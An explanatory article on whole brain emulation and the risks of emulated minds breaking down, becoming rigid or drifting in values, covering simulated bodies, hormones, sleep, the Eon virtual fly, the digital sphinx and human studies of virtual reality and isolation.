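# Safeguards against psychological deterioration in brain emulations

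## What brain emulations are, why they might be trusted, and how they could deteriorate

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Technicians would scan the person's brain in enough detail to record which cells connect to which and how strongly, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model. The running model, called an emulation, would remember what the person remembered and think and act as that person does. Researchers still use the definitions from Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) roadmap, *Whole brain emulation*. No one has yet emulated a human brain.

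In the strict sense, an emulation reproduces the internal workings of a brain, so that it behaves as the person would and for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. It gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the diarist's style and opinions but will probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

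To make an emulation, researchers first record the activity of as many of the living subject's neurons as they can, to learn how the cells respond to one another. After the subject dies, technicians fix the brain tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and image each slice. This detailed scan destroys the brain. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and modelers then write equations for how each neuron fires and how its connections change with use. The finished model still needs senses and some way to act. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, suggests that a simple virtual office with a screen and a keyboard would be enough for most remote work. "Template" can mean either the person whose brain is scanned or the saved state from which operators start copies.

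Once a mind is software, operators can copy it, save its full state at a given moment as a backup, and run it faster or slower by changing the hardware. Each copy starts with the same memories and then has its own experiences. The speed factor is subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it) divided by calendar time. At a speed factor of 1,000, an emulation lives 1,000 years in one calendar year, and an hour's wait for a human colleague's reply lasts nearly six subjective weeks. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) takes 1,000 as the typical speed in a future economy of emulations and assumes that running costs rise roughly in proportion to speed.

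As of late 2026, human brain emulation is a long way off. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest brain map so far, which covers a male fruit fly's roughly 166,000 neurons; a human brain has 86 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish are three to eight years away and that a human emulation is a few decades away. In November, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), it will learn from imaging of roughly 100 people, so it will be a simulation rather than an emulation of any one of them.

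### Why emulations might be trusted

Interest in emulations as trustworthy workers grew out of worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), designed software with the full range of human abilities. Its makers might give it the wrong goals. Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that emulated people would probably be a safer starting point. They called an emulation "a relatively known quantity". It would start with human values, whereas a designed system could have almost any values. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the related argument that people have long practice in predicting other people and could apply it to emulations.

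Emulations might also be trusted because of how they could be tested. Operators could start an emulation from a saved state, watch how it behaves in one situation, then restart it from the same state and try another. Unlike a human recruit, the emulation would not remember the previous test. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds staged situations and direct observation of the running software, which together might give a clear picture of an emulation's loyalties before anyone relied on it. Salamon and Shulman conceded that moral objections might rule out such treatment.

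In their best-known example, they said that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in a similar race over AGI reached emulation first and had the hardware to run emulations at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead would give emulated researchers 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. But the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the likely ceiling at about five times human speed, which would give them only 20 subjective years.

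The memo concludes that "the safety case is weak", partly on the forecast that AGI will arrive well before any human emulation. Salamon and Shulman also had doubts about timing. They saw emulation as an unstable stage because fast emulated researchers could build AGI sooner. Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first, because the brain research it needs also speeds up brain-like AI.

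Other objections concern the values themselves. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes that human motives include aggression and a taste for power. A faithful copy would have those motives too. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that an emulated brain may be less moral than the original because its environment and abilities would be so different. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true emulation would be mostly aligned with human interests, but points out that an uploaded person would be both very powerful and cut off from humanity.

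These last objections seem the most serious for anyone who wants to use the 4,000 years. What people know about human minds comes from minds that live in bodies, among other people, for about a century at most. A test at the start shows what the emulation is like on its first day. After that, either one mind lives longer than any mind ever has, or a series of copies continues the work. If each copy had a subjective career of 40 years, the work would take 100 careers in succession.

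### Breakdown, rigidity and value drift

Even a perfectly accurate emulation could change for the worse in three ways. The cases below are hypothetical, since no real ones exist.

Breakdown is deterioration that a clinician would call illness, such as psychosis, severe depression or confusion. Suppose an emulated chemist works at a speed factor of 1,000 and its operators check in once a calendar day. The chemist spends two years and nine months alone between visits. By the third visit, it believes that the operators are dead and that someone is forging their messages.

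Rigidity means that after long experience an emulation loses its ability to learn and adapt, without being ill. An emulated programmer might work happily for 200 subjective years and keep all its skills, yet be unable to learn a programming language unlike the ones it knows. Hanson expects something like this within a few subjective centuries.

Value drift is a change in what an emulation cares about, without illness or loss of ability. Suppose an emulation guards a dangerous laboratory on the public's behalf, and spends 50 subjective years mostly among copies of itself. It reasons well and learns quickly, but it has come to care much more about the copies than about the slow people outside. Shulman raises the general worry that copies would change their values as their experiences differed. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* similarly says that an emulation and its original would drift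 apart without deliberate countermeasures.

A remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. Regular company might have kept the chemist well, but it would do little for the programmer, whose trouble comes from how much experience it has absorbed. Nor would it have helped the guard, whose loyalties shifted through the company it had. Some remedies could work against each other. Making an old mind as impressionable as a young one would help the programmer, but would presumably also make its values easier to change. A template chosen for very firm convictions might resist drift for a long time but be slow to accept new methods.

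Tests, too, can catch one kind of deterioration and miss another. A psychiatric interview would reveal the chemist's problem and a programming exam would reveal the programmer's, but the guard would pass both. Drift is also awkward because the emulation may approve of it. People revise their values for good reasons as well as bad ones, and the guard could probably give a thoughtful account of how its views developed. But it was put in charge of the laboratory because of its earlier values.

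### Errors in the scan or the model

An emulation could also go wrong because the scan missed something or its equations are wrong. Psychological safeguards do not repair these faults. The risk is considerable because researchers do not yet know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list candidates including particular proteins, the direct electrical links between neurons, and glial cells, which are brain cells other than neurons.

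*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* identifies the rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days as the main source of danger. Most existing models leave these rules out. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. If modelers included the rules but got them slightly wrong, the emulation would, according to the memo, probably be a recognizable person with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality, much as after chronic drug exposure. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also warns that if researchers fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, the resulting model might behave just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge.

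*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) presents an extreme version in a thought experiment. A fictional company builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of people. After the computational equivalent of several million years of biological processing, Emma's thinking resembles that of a person who is dreaming or psychotic. Emma never had a healthy mind to lose, though an observer might call her condition a breakdown.

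Deliberate edits carry a similar risk. Shulman expects that most attempts to alter emulations, for instance by mimicking drugs or neurosurgery in the software, would leave them impaired or mentally ill, and also fears that competition could force the adoption of edits that raise productivity but cause more insanity or change emulations' values.

A model error whose effects emerge slowly could look much like value drift or the early stages of an illness. Researchers could try to tell them apart by starting several copies from the same backup and varying their company, work and rest. If all the copies go wrong in the same way after the same amount of subjective time, a model error is the more likely cause. But the test could mislead, because a fault in emotional regulation might appear only under isolation, and better company would then hide the fault without removing it.

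### The safeguards and the evidence for them

Some proposed safeguards apply while an emulation is running. A simulated body and surroundings control what reaches the mind, and are meant to provide the sensations, sleep and company that a human brain is used to. Another safeguard is to choose carefully whom to scan. Shulman recommends choosing early emulations carefully, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports a proposal to emulate particularly moral people.

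Other safeguards use the mind's stored state. Restoring replaces a running emulation with its backup, which erases everything it has learned since the backup was made. A short-task copy, which Hanson calls a "spur", starts for one job and then ends or retires, ideally before it has had time to change much. Shulman suggests that copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time to limit such change. These safeguards disrupt continuity, the unbroken chain of memory, intention and character that links an earlier self to a later one.

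A fast emulation cannot hold an ordinary conversation with a human. At 1,000 times human speed, a sentence that takes five seconds to say lasts nearly an hour and a half of subjective time. Resynchronization means slowing or pausing the emulation so that it can take part in human society at human speed, which interrupts its work. A runtime cap limits how much subjective time one emulation may live at working speed. In slow retirement, an emulation that has finished its working life keeps running far below human speed. If cost is proportional to speed, an emulation at one-thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much per calendar year as one at human speed.

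The evidence for all of this is indirect, and much of it is argument. Thought experiments like Emma's can show that a failure is possible but give little idea of how likely it is. Calculations based on an emulation's speed are exact once a speed factor is chosen, but published guesses for that factor range from 5 to more than 1,000. Simulated animals provide a little experimental evidence, mostly about whether a model brain can steer a body. The best-publicized one, a fruit fly, largely lacks learning, hormonal change and internal state, as its maker, Eon Systems, acknowledges in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), so it has almost nothing that could deteriorate. Lifelike movement also doesn't prove that a model is accurate. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that a network based on a worm's wiring can also drive a simulated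 fly's body.

Comparable human cases, such as prisoners in isolation or crews who spend the winter at polar stations, are the strongest evidence about breakdown, at least over months and years, because they involve real human minds under strain. They cover rigidity and value drift over one lifetime at most. The longest human life on record is 122 years, which an emulation at a speed factor of 1,000 would live through in about six and a half weeks.

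## What a simulated body has to supply

A brain scan leaves out the body, but much of what a brain does is send signals to the body and respond to what comes back. A simulated body has to supply the body's side of that exchange. If it does so badly, an emulated person could become ill even with an accurate copy of the brain.

Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, worked out what a substitute body would have to supply to the philosophers' imaginary brain in a vat, which lives outside its body while a computer stimulates its nerves. They argue that the brain generates most of its own activity and that its needs change from moment to moment with that activity, whereas most versions of the story treat it as a device that outside signals control. Blood flow, for example, rises in regions that become more active. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that any vat that worked would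 be "a surrogate body", because it would have to track the brain's activity and respond to it, while the brain in turn regulated the vat.

They also suspect that the body is part of what makes up consciousness, as well as a support for it. Emulation builders can use the argument without settling that question. If some brain processes cannot occur without responses from a body, the simulation must provide them either way.

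As Linssen and Lemmens (2016) point out in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, an emulation needs no oxygen or nutrients, so a simulated body does not have to provide life support. But the processes that keep a biological body alive often also carry information to the brain. When the brain needs more sugar, it makes the adrenal glands release the hormones cortisol and adrenaline. Insulin release falls, muscle and fat take up less sugar, and blood sugar rises. Emulated neurons cannot starve, so a programmer might delete the whole loop. That would also remove the cortisol that travels back to the brain and acts on receptors there, which is how the brain keeps its own stress response in check.

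### The traffic between brain and body

The simulation must compute the light that falls on each retina, the sound that reaches each ear, pressure and vibration on the skin, taste, smell and balance, and then convert all of this into nerve impulses. Linssen and Lemmens suggest including the retinas and spinal cord in the emulation and connecting it to the simulated body at the peripheral nerves, which run between the spinal cord and the rest of the body. Researchers understand the signals in these nerves better than those deep in the brain, and already read and write them for artificial limbs. However, technicians would then have to scan more than the brain, or modelers would have to fill in a generic spinal cord.

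Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, doubts that sending pictures straight to the visual part of the brain would work, although it would be simpler. He told Gizmodo that people see by moving their eyes in quick jumps, so what they see depends on what they do. He adds that objects lose much of their identity if they do not vibrate when handled. Realistic touch may need around 1,000 updates per second. The nearest human comparison to an emulation with no sensory input is sensory deprivation, which can make healthy volunteers hallucinate. Conflicting senses are a milder problem. Many people feel sick when they see motion that their inner ear does not detect, and an emulation with a badly timed sense of balance might feel sick all the time.

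To produce movement, the simulation reads the impulses that leave the brain for the muscles, computes the forces on the bones and joints, and moves the limbs. It must then send back signals about how far each muscle has stretched, because people use this feedback to know where their limbs are and to correct a movement halfway through. Details that seem dispensable, such as momentum, can also matter. Sandberg points out that a virtual body without momentum would probably move too quickly to control. An emulation with poor movement feedback would be clumsy at first, but it is harder to say whether it would also become distressed.

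Interoception is the sense of the body's interior, including heartbeat, breathing, a full stomach and a tight chest. To provide it, the simulation needs organs that respond to the brain's commands and send back signals about their state. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has proposed, in his somatic marker hypothesis, that these signals guide emotion and decisions. Sandberg's example is butterflies in the stomach, which signal nervousness to parts of the mind that hadn't yet registered it. Without them, fear would feel different. That might be pleasant, but fear is useful to an emulation in charge of something dangerous. If Damasio is right, an emulation without these signals might also make worse decisions while its reasoning seemed intact.

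Sandberg notes that most hormones change over seconds to minutes and in fairly simple ways, so simulating their spread takes little computation compared with simulating the brain. Researchers can also map which neurons have receptors for them. The harder problem, which Sandberg calls a "headache", is working out what controls their production. Two kinds of error seem likely. A modeler might fix a hormone at one level, so that the brain's signals to change it would have no effect. An emulation could then stay hungry indefinitely because eating never changed the hormone levels in its simulated blood. Or the modeler might take the starting levels from the scan, which records a brain at or after death, when stress hormones are unlikely to be at their everyday levels.

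The immune system also affects the brain. During an infection, immune cells release proteins called cytokines, which make people tired, withdrawn and low in mood. An emulation cannot catch an infection, so its simulated body could hold cytokines at a healthy level. That level may not be zero, since some cytokines seem to play a part in normal sleep and memory. The role of gut microbes is less certain. The neuroscientist John Cryan suspects they influence mood through nerves, hormones and the immune system, but the gut holds about 100 trillion of them and nobody knows which ones matter. Sandberg thinks they may be unimportant, and recommends testing this in living people first, by changing their gut microbes and watching for effects.

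Sleep pressure is the need for sleep that builds while a person is awake. It comes partly from adenosine, which caffeine blocks. Adenosine is a by-product of cells' energy use and accumulates in the brain. Emulated neurons have no metabolism, so they produce no adenosine unless modelers add it. An operator who wants emulations to work long days has a reason to leave it out.

Sleep helps make memories last, and one disputed hypothesis holds that it also weakens connections between neurons that grew stronger during the day. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the basic learning rule used in brain models, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together, leads to runaway growth in those connections unless modelers add something to stabilize it. If sleep helps stabilize a real brain, an emulation that never felt tired could skip it and slowly become unstable. People who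 stay awake for several days often begin to hallucinate, though nobody knows whether an emulation would.

### A generic body or the original one

Zanichelli and colleagues set out two positions on how closely the simulated body must match the one that the template had.

One argument for reproducing the original body is that the brain has adapted to it over a lifetime. Learned movements depend on the length and weight of particular limbs, and some of the learning is in the spinal cord, so a different body might make old skills useless. Hormones and other body chemistry also shape a person's usual temperament and drives. On this view, a faithful emulation could require reconstructing the body's mechanics and chemistry.

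The other side holds that a person's identity lies in long-term memories and personality, which the brain stores, while hormones mainly produce passing states. People remain themselves after losing limbs or organs, or after receiving artificial replacements for parts of the ear or eye. The brain's sensory and movement areas are laid out as maps of the body, which gives engineers a plausible way to connect new inputs and outputs. On this view, a generic body would be enough as long as it provides a working feedback loop and the brain can adapt to it.

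The second position is persuasive about the body's mechanics but weaker on its chemistry, because it addresses identity and the worry here is health. Someone with an underactive thyroid can become severely depressed, and a large excess of cortisol can cause psychosis. These patients are still the same people, but they are ill. The examples of replacement parts are also limited, since each patient changed one part and kept the rest of a familiar body, while an emulation would have its whole body replaced at once.

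One compromise would be to use a generic skeleton and muscles but match the chemistry to the individual. Doctors could measure the template's hormones over months of ordinary life, including meals, exercise, sleep and stress, and modelers could adjust the simulated glands until they produced similar levels. This would take far less work than rebuilding an entire body. Sandberg, who would leave out the spleen, expects an approximation to be good enough for most of the body.

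### Why the brain must be able to adapt

A generic body works only if the emulation has plasticity, the capacity of connections between neurons to change with experience. An experiment by Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi, which Zanichelli and colleagues cite in support of using the original body, shows how this adaptation works. Volunteers held the handle of a robot arm and reached for targets while the robot pushed their hands sideways. Their first reaches curved off course but straightened with practice. When the robot stopped pushing, their hands veered the other way, because their brains had learned to cancel the push and were still doing so.

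An emulation in an unfamiliar body would start with the same kind of error. For example, if its arm were two centimeters shorter than the template's, its hand would stop short of a cup it reached for. Feedback from the eyes and muscles would then change connections in the brain, making the next reach slightly more accurate. If those connections could not change, the emulation would keep missing by the same distance.

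Most existing brain models lack lasting plasticity, and so do the two designs that Zanichelli and colleagues used to estimate the hardware that emulations would need. The simpler design treats each neuron as a single point. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and includes changes in connection strength that fade within seconds. An emulation built to either design could not get used to a new body, so its simulated body would have to match the original more closely than if it could learn.

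Adapting would also take time. Sandberg guesses that new emulations will spend "an inordinate time" adjusting their bodies, and that extra arms would need a new patch of cortex to control them. Operators could speed this up by making the brain's movement areas more plastic, though the emulation would still need practice. They could also let one emulation adapt and start all later copies from its saved state.

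### Why the body must keep the brain's time

Feedback is useful only if it arrives while the brain can still act on it. If an emulation with a speed factor of 1,000 controls an ordinary robot, a reach that takes the robot half a second lasts more than eight minutes for the emulation. No one could control an arm by feel at that pace. A fast emulation can operate slow machinery as a person operates a distant spacecraft, by sending instructions and waiting, but the body it lives in has to be simulated and run at the emulation's speed.

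The body's chemistry must also keep pace with the brain. If a programmer sped up the brain but not the glands, a burst of cortisol that should last an hour would last for weeks of subjective time. Sleep pressure and the daily rhythm must speed up too. At a thousandfold speedup, a subjective day lasts about 86 calendar seconds, and 1,000 touch updates per subjective second become a million per calendar second. The body probably still needs little computation compared with the brain, but it adds to the computation required for every increase in speed.

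### The Eon Systems fly

The closest thing to a working example is a virtual fruit fly that Eon Systems presented in March 2026. In the company's video, the fly walks toward food, stops to clean off virtual dust, then walks on and starts to eat.

Eon assembled its simulated fly largely from other researchers' work. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections, taken from the wiring of an adult fly. Each neuron is a very simple unit that adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. A separate model of the fly's visual system covers 64 types of cell. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 independent joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics program computes forces and contacts.

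The brain model and the simulated body take turns. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons. The brain model computes its response, and the software reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain toward the body. The software converts their activity into simple instructions and simulates the body's movement for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. Eon says that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviors. An emulation at a speed factor of 1,000 would need the same exchange every 15 microseconds of calendar time. Light in an optical fiber travels about three kilometers in that time, so the brain and body would have to run on nearby machines.

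The brain model activates one type of descending neuron for forward speed, two for steering and others for grooming, and controllers in the body move the legs. Eon's team trained the walking controller to imitate real flies and chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect, for example, turning speed. The model has no nerve cord, which in a real fly turns signals from more than 1,000 descending neurons, working in groups, into leg movements. The company calls the visual activity in the video somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on behavior.

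A real fly also responds to sugar differently when it is hungry, full, aroused or ready to lay eggs. Eon's fly cannot do this because it has no hormones or internal state. Simulating it is therefore a rough test of the senses and movement that doesn't cover the other signals between brain and body.

Eon's chief executive announced the fly on social media as an upload, and neuroscientists objected. The fullest criticism is *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation. It argues that a body with built-in walking controllers can hide the brain model's mistakes, because the controllers turn even a badly timed signal into a proper step. The virtual world may also hide mistakes if it offers only one sensible action at each moment, because nobody can then tell whether the brain model is choosing. The foundation also points out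 that the visual model does not describe any particular fly, and that an upload should carry an individual's memories. To test an upload, researchers would have to compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly, including when it is doing nothing in particular.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, saying that the simulation was not a full copy of a fly and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. That seems right. Joining a whole-brain wiring model to a body in a closed loop is still useful progress, though it is much less than the word "upload" suggested.

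Ready-made walking controllers would be a shortcut for human emulations, but a controller that automatically corrected an emulation's movements would hide warning signs from anyone watching for a breakdown. Slowed movement is a common sign of severe depression, and clumsiness or tremor can be an early sign of neurological trouble. Carboncopies Foundation allows that some replacements of this kind may be acceptable, and an emulation that works in an office hardly needs an authentic gait to do its job.

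### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington illustrated Turaga's point with the digital sphinx, a simulated fly driven by a worm's wiring.

*C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, has no legs and moves by wriggling. The simulated fly had 148 sensors for the angles and motion of its body and legs, and the team connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. It then placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs. The team left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained the artificial network to reproduce the recorded movements of real flies, using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards.

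The sphinx walked much like a fly. Since the worm's nervous system contains no information about walking on six legs, the skill must have come from the trained network in between. The worm contributed only activity patterns rich enough for that network to use. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons provide this. Brunton's team thought a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

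How much this counts against Eon's fly depends on how Eon built it. The Transmitter reports that the company also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts. Eon's own account describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand, using descending neurons whose roles are known from experiments. Such a link is more meaningful than random wiring. Still, in both cases most of the skill in walking lies outside the brain model, so lifelike walking is weak evidence that the brain and body are correctly joined.

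The sphinx also suggests a test for human emulations. Engineers could keep the simulated body and the connecting software but replace the emulated brain with a scrambled one. If the body still walks and gestures convincingly, its behavior is no evidence that the real emulation's signals are getting through. The software might be replacing the emulation's commands with better ones without anyone noticing, which could matter a great deal to the emulated person. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* warns that a replica of a brain may behave in unintended ways if it receives inputs that differ from the original's.

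### Experiments on people in virtual bodies

Experiments show that people accept a strange body quickly. In *Rubber hands 'feel' touch that eyes see* (1998), Botvinick and Cohen hid the left hand of each of ten volunteers behind a screen, put a rubber hand in view, and stroked both hands with paintbrushes at the same time for ten minutes. Many reported feeling the touch on the rubber hand, as though it were their own.

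Many laboratories have reproduced the effect but disagree about its cause. Lush and colleagues (2020) tested 353 people and found that those who responded more to hypnotic suggestion also reported a stronger illusion. Some of the effect may therefore come from volunteers experiencing what they think the experimenter expects. Other researchers dispute this, pointing out that the illusion weakens when the brushstrokes are out of time with each other. The timing result is useful for emulations because it suggests that a body feels like one's own when sight and touch agree.

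A virtual body can also change behavior. Yee and Bailenson, in *The Proteus Effect* (2007), gave 50 volunteers avatars of different heights and had them bargain over money in virtual reality. Of those with short avatars, 72% accepted an unfair offer, compared with 38% of those with tall ones. The groups were small, but a 2020 review by Ratan and colleagues combined 46 experiments on avatars and found a modest, fairly consistent effect, with correlations of about 0.22 to 0.26. The effect was on behavior during short sessions, and nobody has shown that an avatar changes a person's lasting values. But an emulation would have its avatar all its life, and operators who gave it a small, deferential-looking body might get a more compliant worker than the template was.

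A simulated face is probably worth having, but its effect on mood looks small. Gizmodo's article cites a 1988 study in which people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile, responded more happily to amusing material. If this effect were strong, an emulation would need a working face to have normal moods. But in 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,894 people and found almost no difference. A later project with 3,878 people in 19 countries found that deliberately smiling, or copying a smile, makes people feel slightly happier, while the result for the pen was inconclusive.

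Virtual reality can also leave people feeling detached from themselves or their surroundings, a state called dissociation. Aardema and colleagues (2010) tested 30 healthy volunteers before and after a session and found that dissociation increased and their sense of being present in the real world fell. Peckmann and colleagues (2022) compared playing the same game in virtual reality and on an ordinary screen in a randomized trial of 80 people. Symptoms rose immediately after virtual reality but did not last. Their brevity is mildly reassuring, though an emulation would have no ordinary world to return to after a session.

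These experiments are good evidence that people can adapt, at least for an hour, to a body that looks and moves differently. But all the volunteers kept their own hearts, hormones and need for sleep, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about whether people can adapt to a body that works differently inside.

### Which channels look indispensable

Movement may matter less for sanity than it first appears. People with high spinal injuries lose most movement and feeling below the neck and usually remain mentally well, and locked-in patients, who can often move little more than their eyes, can stay lucid for years. But both groups still see and hear, their hormones still circulate, and the vagus nerve still carries signals from their organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. An emulation needs movement to work and to adapt to its body, but it could probably survive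 a poor simulation of movement.

Sensory input, a responsive hormone system and sleep look indispensable, mainly because no one has ever stayed well for long without them. The most important requirement for the hormone system is probably that when the brain signals for more or less of a hormone, the level changes and the brain detects the change. No one knows how closely hormone levels must match the template's, or what would happen if the simulation left out signals from particular organs, the immune system or the gut microbes, or replaced sleep with some faster form of maintenance.

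Researchers cannot answer these questions with today's virtual flies. They might with an emulated mouse, if they could run copies each missing one channel and compare their sleep, learning and behavior over a simulated lifetime. But a mouse could not report that its fear no longer felt like fear.

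## What simulated surroundings and company have to supply

An emulation with a well-made body also needs somewhere to live. The simple virtual office that Cold Takes describes would do for most jobs, but an emulation that never left it would be in something close to solitary confinement, where many prisoners become withdrawn, paranoid or suicidal. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a 2013 talk by Sandberg, raises the possibility that emulations would find even online worlds like Second Life too boring.

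Designers can easily vary the weather, the rooms and the view, and can make the light rise and fall over each subjective day to guide the body's daily rhythm. They can also give every emulation a room of its own, since adding virtual space takes almost no extra resources. Spacecraft crews seldom have private rooms, and *Prospects for Psychological Support in Interplanetary Expeditions* recommends virtual reality partly because it could give them some personal space. Privacy from the operators is harder to provide, because whoever runs the software can inspect everything in it. An emulation that knows this may stop confiding in anyone.

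An emulation also needs meaningful work. One hired to solve real problems is better off than a prisoner in this respect, but it might wait a very long time for results. If a laboratory takes a month to test a new safety procedure, an emulation at a speed factor of 1,000 waits 83 subjective years for the result. It would need other projects that produce results within subjective days or weeks, such as software, mathematics or something it can build in the virtual world.

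An emulation's actions in its simulated surroundings should have consequences. If broken cups mend themselves overnight and nobody remembers a quarrel, the emulation might become careless and carry the habit into work where mistakes are dangerous.

### Why company costs more than scenery

Scenery takes few resources to simulate because nothing in it has to think. Designers build a forest once and reuse it for everyone, and the computer draws only the part that someone is looking at. *The scent of serenity* (Abbott, Russell and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual garden, forest and beach that sailors on a US Navy ship could explore freely, all generated by a single Dell computer. Speeding up the scenery, like speeding up the simulated body, would take little computing power compared with speeding up the brain.

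Company is harder to simulate than surroundings. A scripted character can be pleasant for an evening, but a friend of several years remembers old conversations, notices changes of mood, has their own troubles and sometimes refuses a request. Software that did all this convincingly would need something like a mind. Hanson expects emulations to spend their leisure in spectacularly comfortable and beautiful virtual worlds, but usually without active, intelligent non-player characters (characters that no player controls), because these would be "prohibitively expensive".

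That forecast dates from 2016 and assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. AI now looks likely to reach that halfway point before then. Language models already hold long, fluent conversations, and they almost certainly need much less computation than a detailed model of a human brain would. Artificial companions may therefore be affordable, though they won't necessarily be good company.

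Companions must also run at the same speed, on hardware fairly close by. Hanson puts the limit at about 15 kilometers for emulations that run at 1,000 times human speed and want to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes a tenth of a subjective second to travel that distance and back.

### Other people, copies and artificial characters

The obvious companions are other emulated people. Running five of them to keep one worker company would make the worker six times as expensive, but colleagues who also work pay for themselves. Hanson expects operators in large labor markets to copy whole teams together. Such teams would socialize mostly among themselves, almost never break up, and quickly develop their own cultures. That would provide company at no extra cost, but the team would have no newcomers, and its members would have nowhere to go after a quarrel.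 Over subjective decades, they could also drift away from outsiders together. Operators could reduce the risk by moving people between teams, though each team would then work less well.

Copies of one person are even easier to bring together and know each other's history perfectly, but they make the same mistakes. Suppose a chemist has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking a flaw in a plan. Three different chemists who err independently would all overlook it one time in a thousand. Three fresh copies of the same chemist would all overlook it about one time in ten, and their agreement would feel like strong confirmation.

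Copies become more independent as their experiences differ, but they keep the same training and much the same temperament. A chemist who suspects that the operators are dead would hear little disagreement from copies who had noticed the same silence. Hanson expects groups of copies to avoid internal arguments for the sake of unity, which would make the problem worse. But he also expects people to allow only one copy of each person in any social setting, to avoid complicated relationships. That custom would expose each copy to people who think differently.

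Artificial characters pose a different problem because designers choose their personalities. A designer who wants an emulation to stay cheerful will be tempted to give it companions that flatter it, agree with it and never need anything. The emulation would then get no practice in caring about anyone whose wishes conflict with its own, an ability that a guard at a dangerous laboratory ought to keep.

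More independent characters would avoid this but might be able to suffer. In *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019) argue that few people could stay happy without other minds, so a private world built for one person would probably need characters in it. Those characters might suffer from mistreatment, or from boredom if they experienced time at a different rate. They propose giving each inhabitant an extra sense that detects signs of suffering in the characters it deals with, and requiring the inhabitant to stop the cause. They acknowledge that this would not help characters who were bored or who hurt each other.

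A varied group of working colleagues seems to be the best company for an emulation. They require no extra resources, they have their own reasons for disagreeing, and nobody designed them to please.

### Trials at work, in prison and among isolated crews

No one can yet test virtual surroundings on an emulation, but researchers have tried them on people. *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022) reports the longest controlled trial of office work in virtual reality. Sixteen university staff did their own jobs in a headset for five eight-hour days and at an ordinary desk for another five, with half starting in the headset. They rated their well-being at 4.25 on a seven-point scale in the headset and 5.31 at the desk, and they were more anxious and frustrated in the headset. The change of workplace accounted for about half of the variation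 in well-being left after allowing for the other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared 0.49), a large effect. Two more volunteers gave up on their first day in virtual reality because of migraine, nausea and anxiety.

These results mostly concern the headset. Biener's team deliberately matched the virtual workplace to the real one as closely as possible, with the same display size and keyboard, so the volunteers had the discomfort of virtual reality without the scenery or company it could offer. Their eye strain eased during the week, and *Hold Tight* (2024), a study of video from the same experiment, describes how they adjusted their behavior. They did not adapt enough to make working in the headset as good as working at a real desk.

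Longer use may help more. In *Long-Term Experiences from Working with Extended Reality in the Wild*, Biener, Winston and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had regularly used an Apple Vision Pro headset for at least six months. They had got used to it and said it could make them more productive. But all ten were still using it by choice, so the study left out people who had given up.

Biener and colleagues describe two other experiments relevant to the design of a virtual workplace. Guo's team had 27 people work in a virtual office for eight hours and concluded that the need to belong matters in long sessions but not in short ones. Li's team found that people preferred natural settings but got more done in places that looked like offices.

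Nadkarni, Hasbach and colleagues (2017), in *Impacts of nature imagery on people in severely nature-deprived environments*, tested much simpler surroundings on men in solitary confinement in Oregon. For a year, prisoners in one block of 24 cells could watch nature videos for 45 minutes, up to five times a week, while those in a matching block could not. The main finding was that prisoners with the videos had 26% fewer violent infractions.

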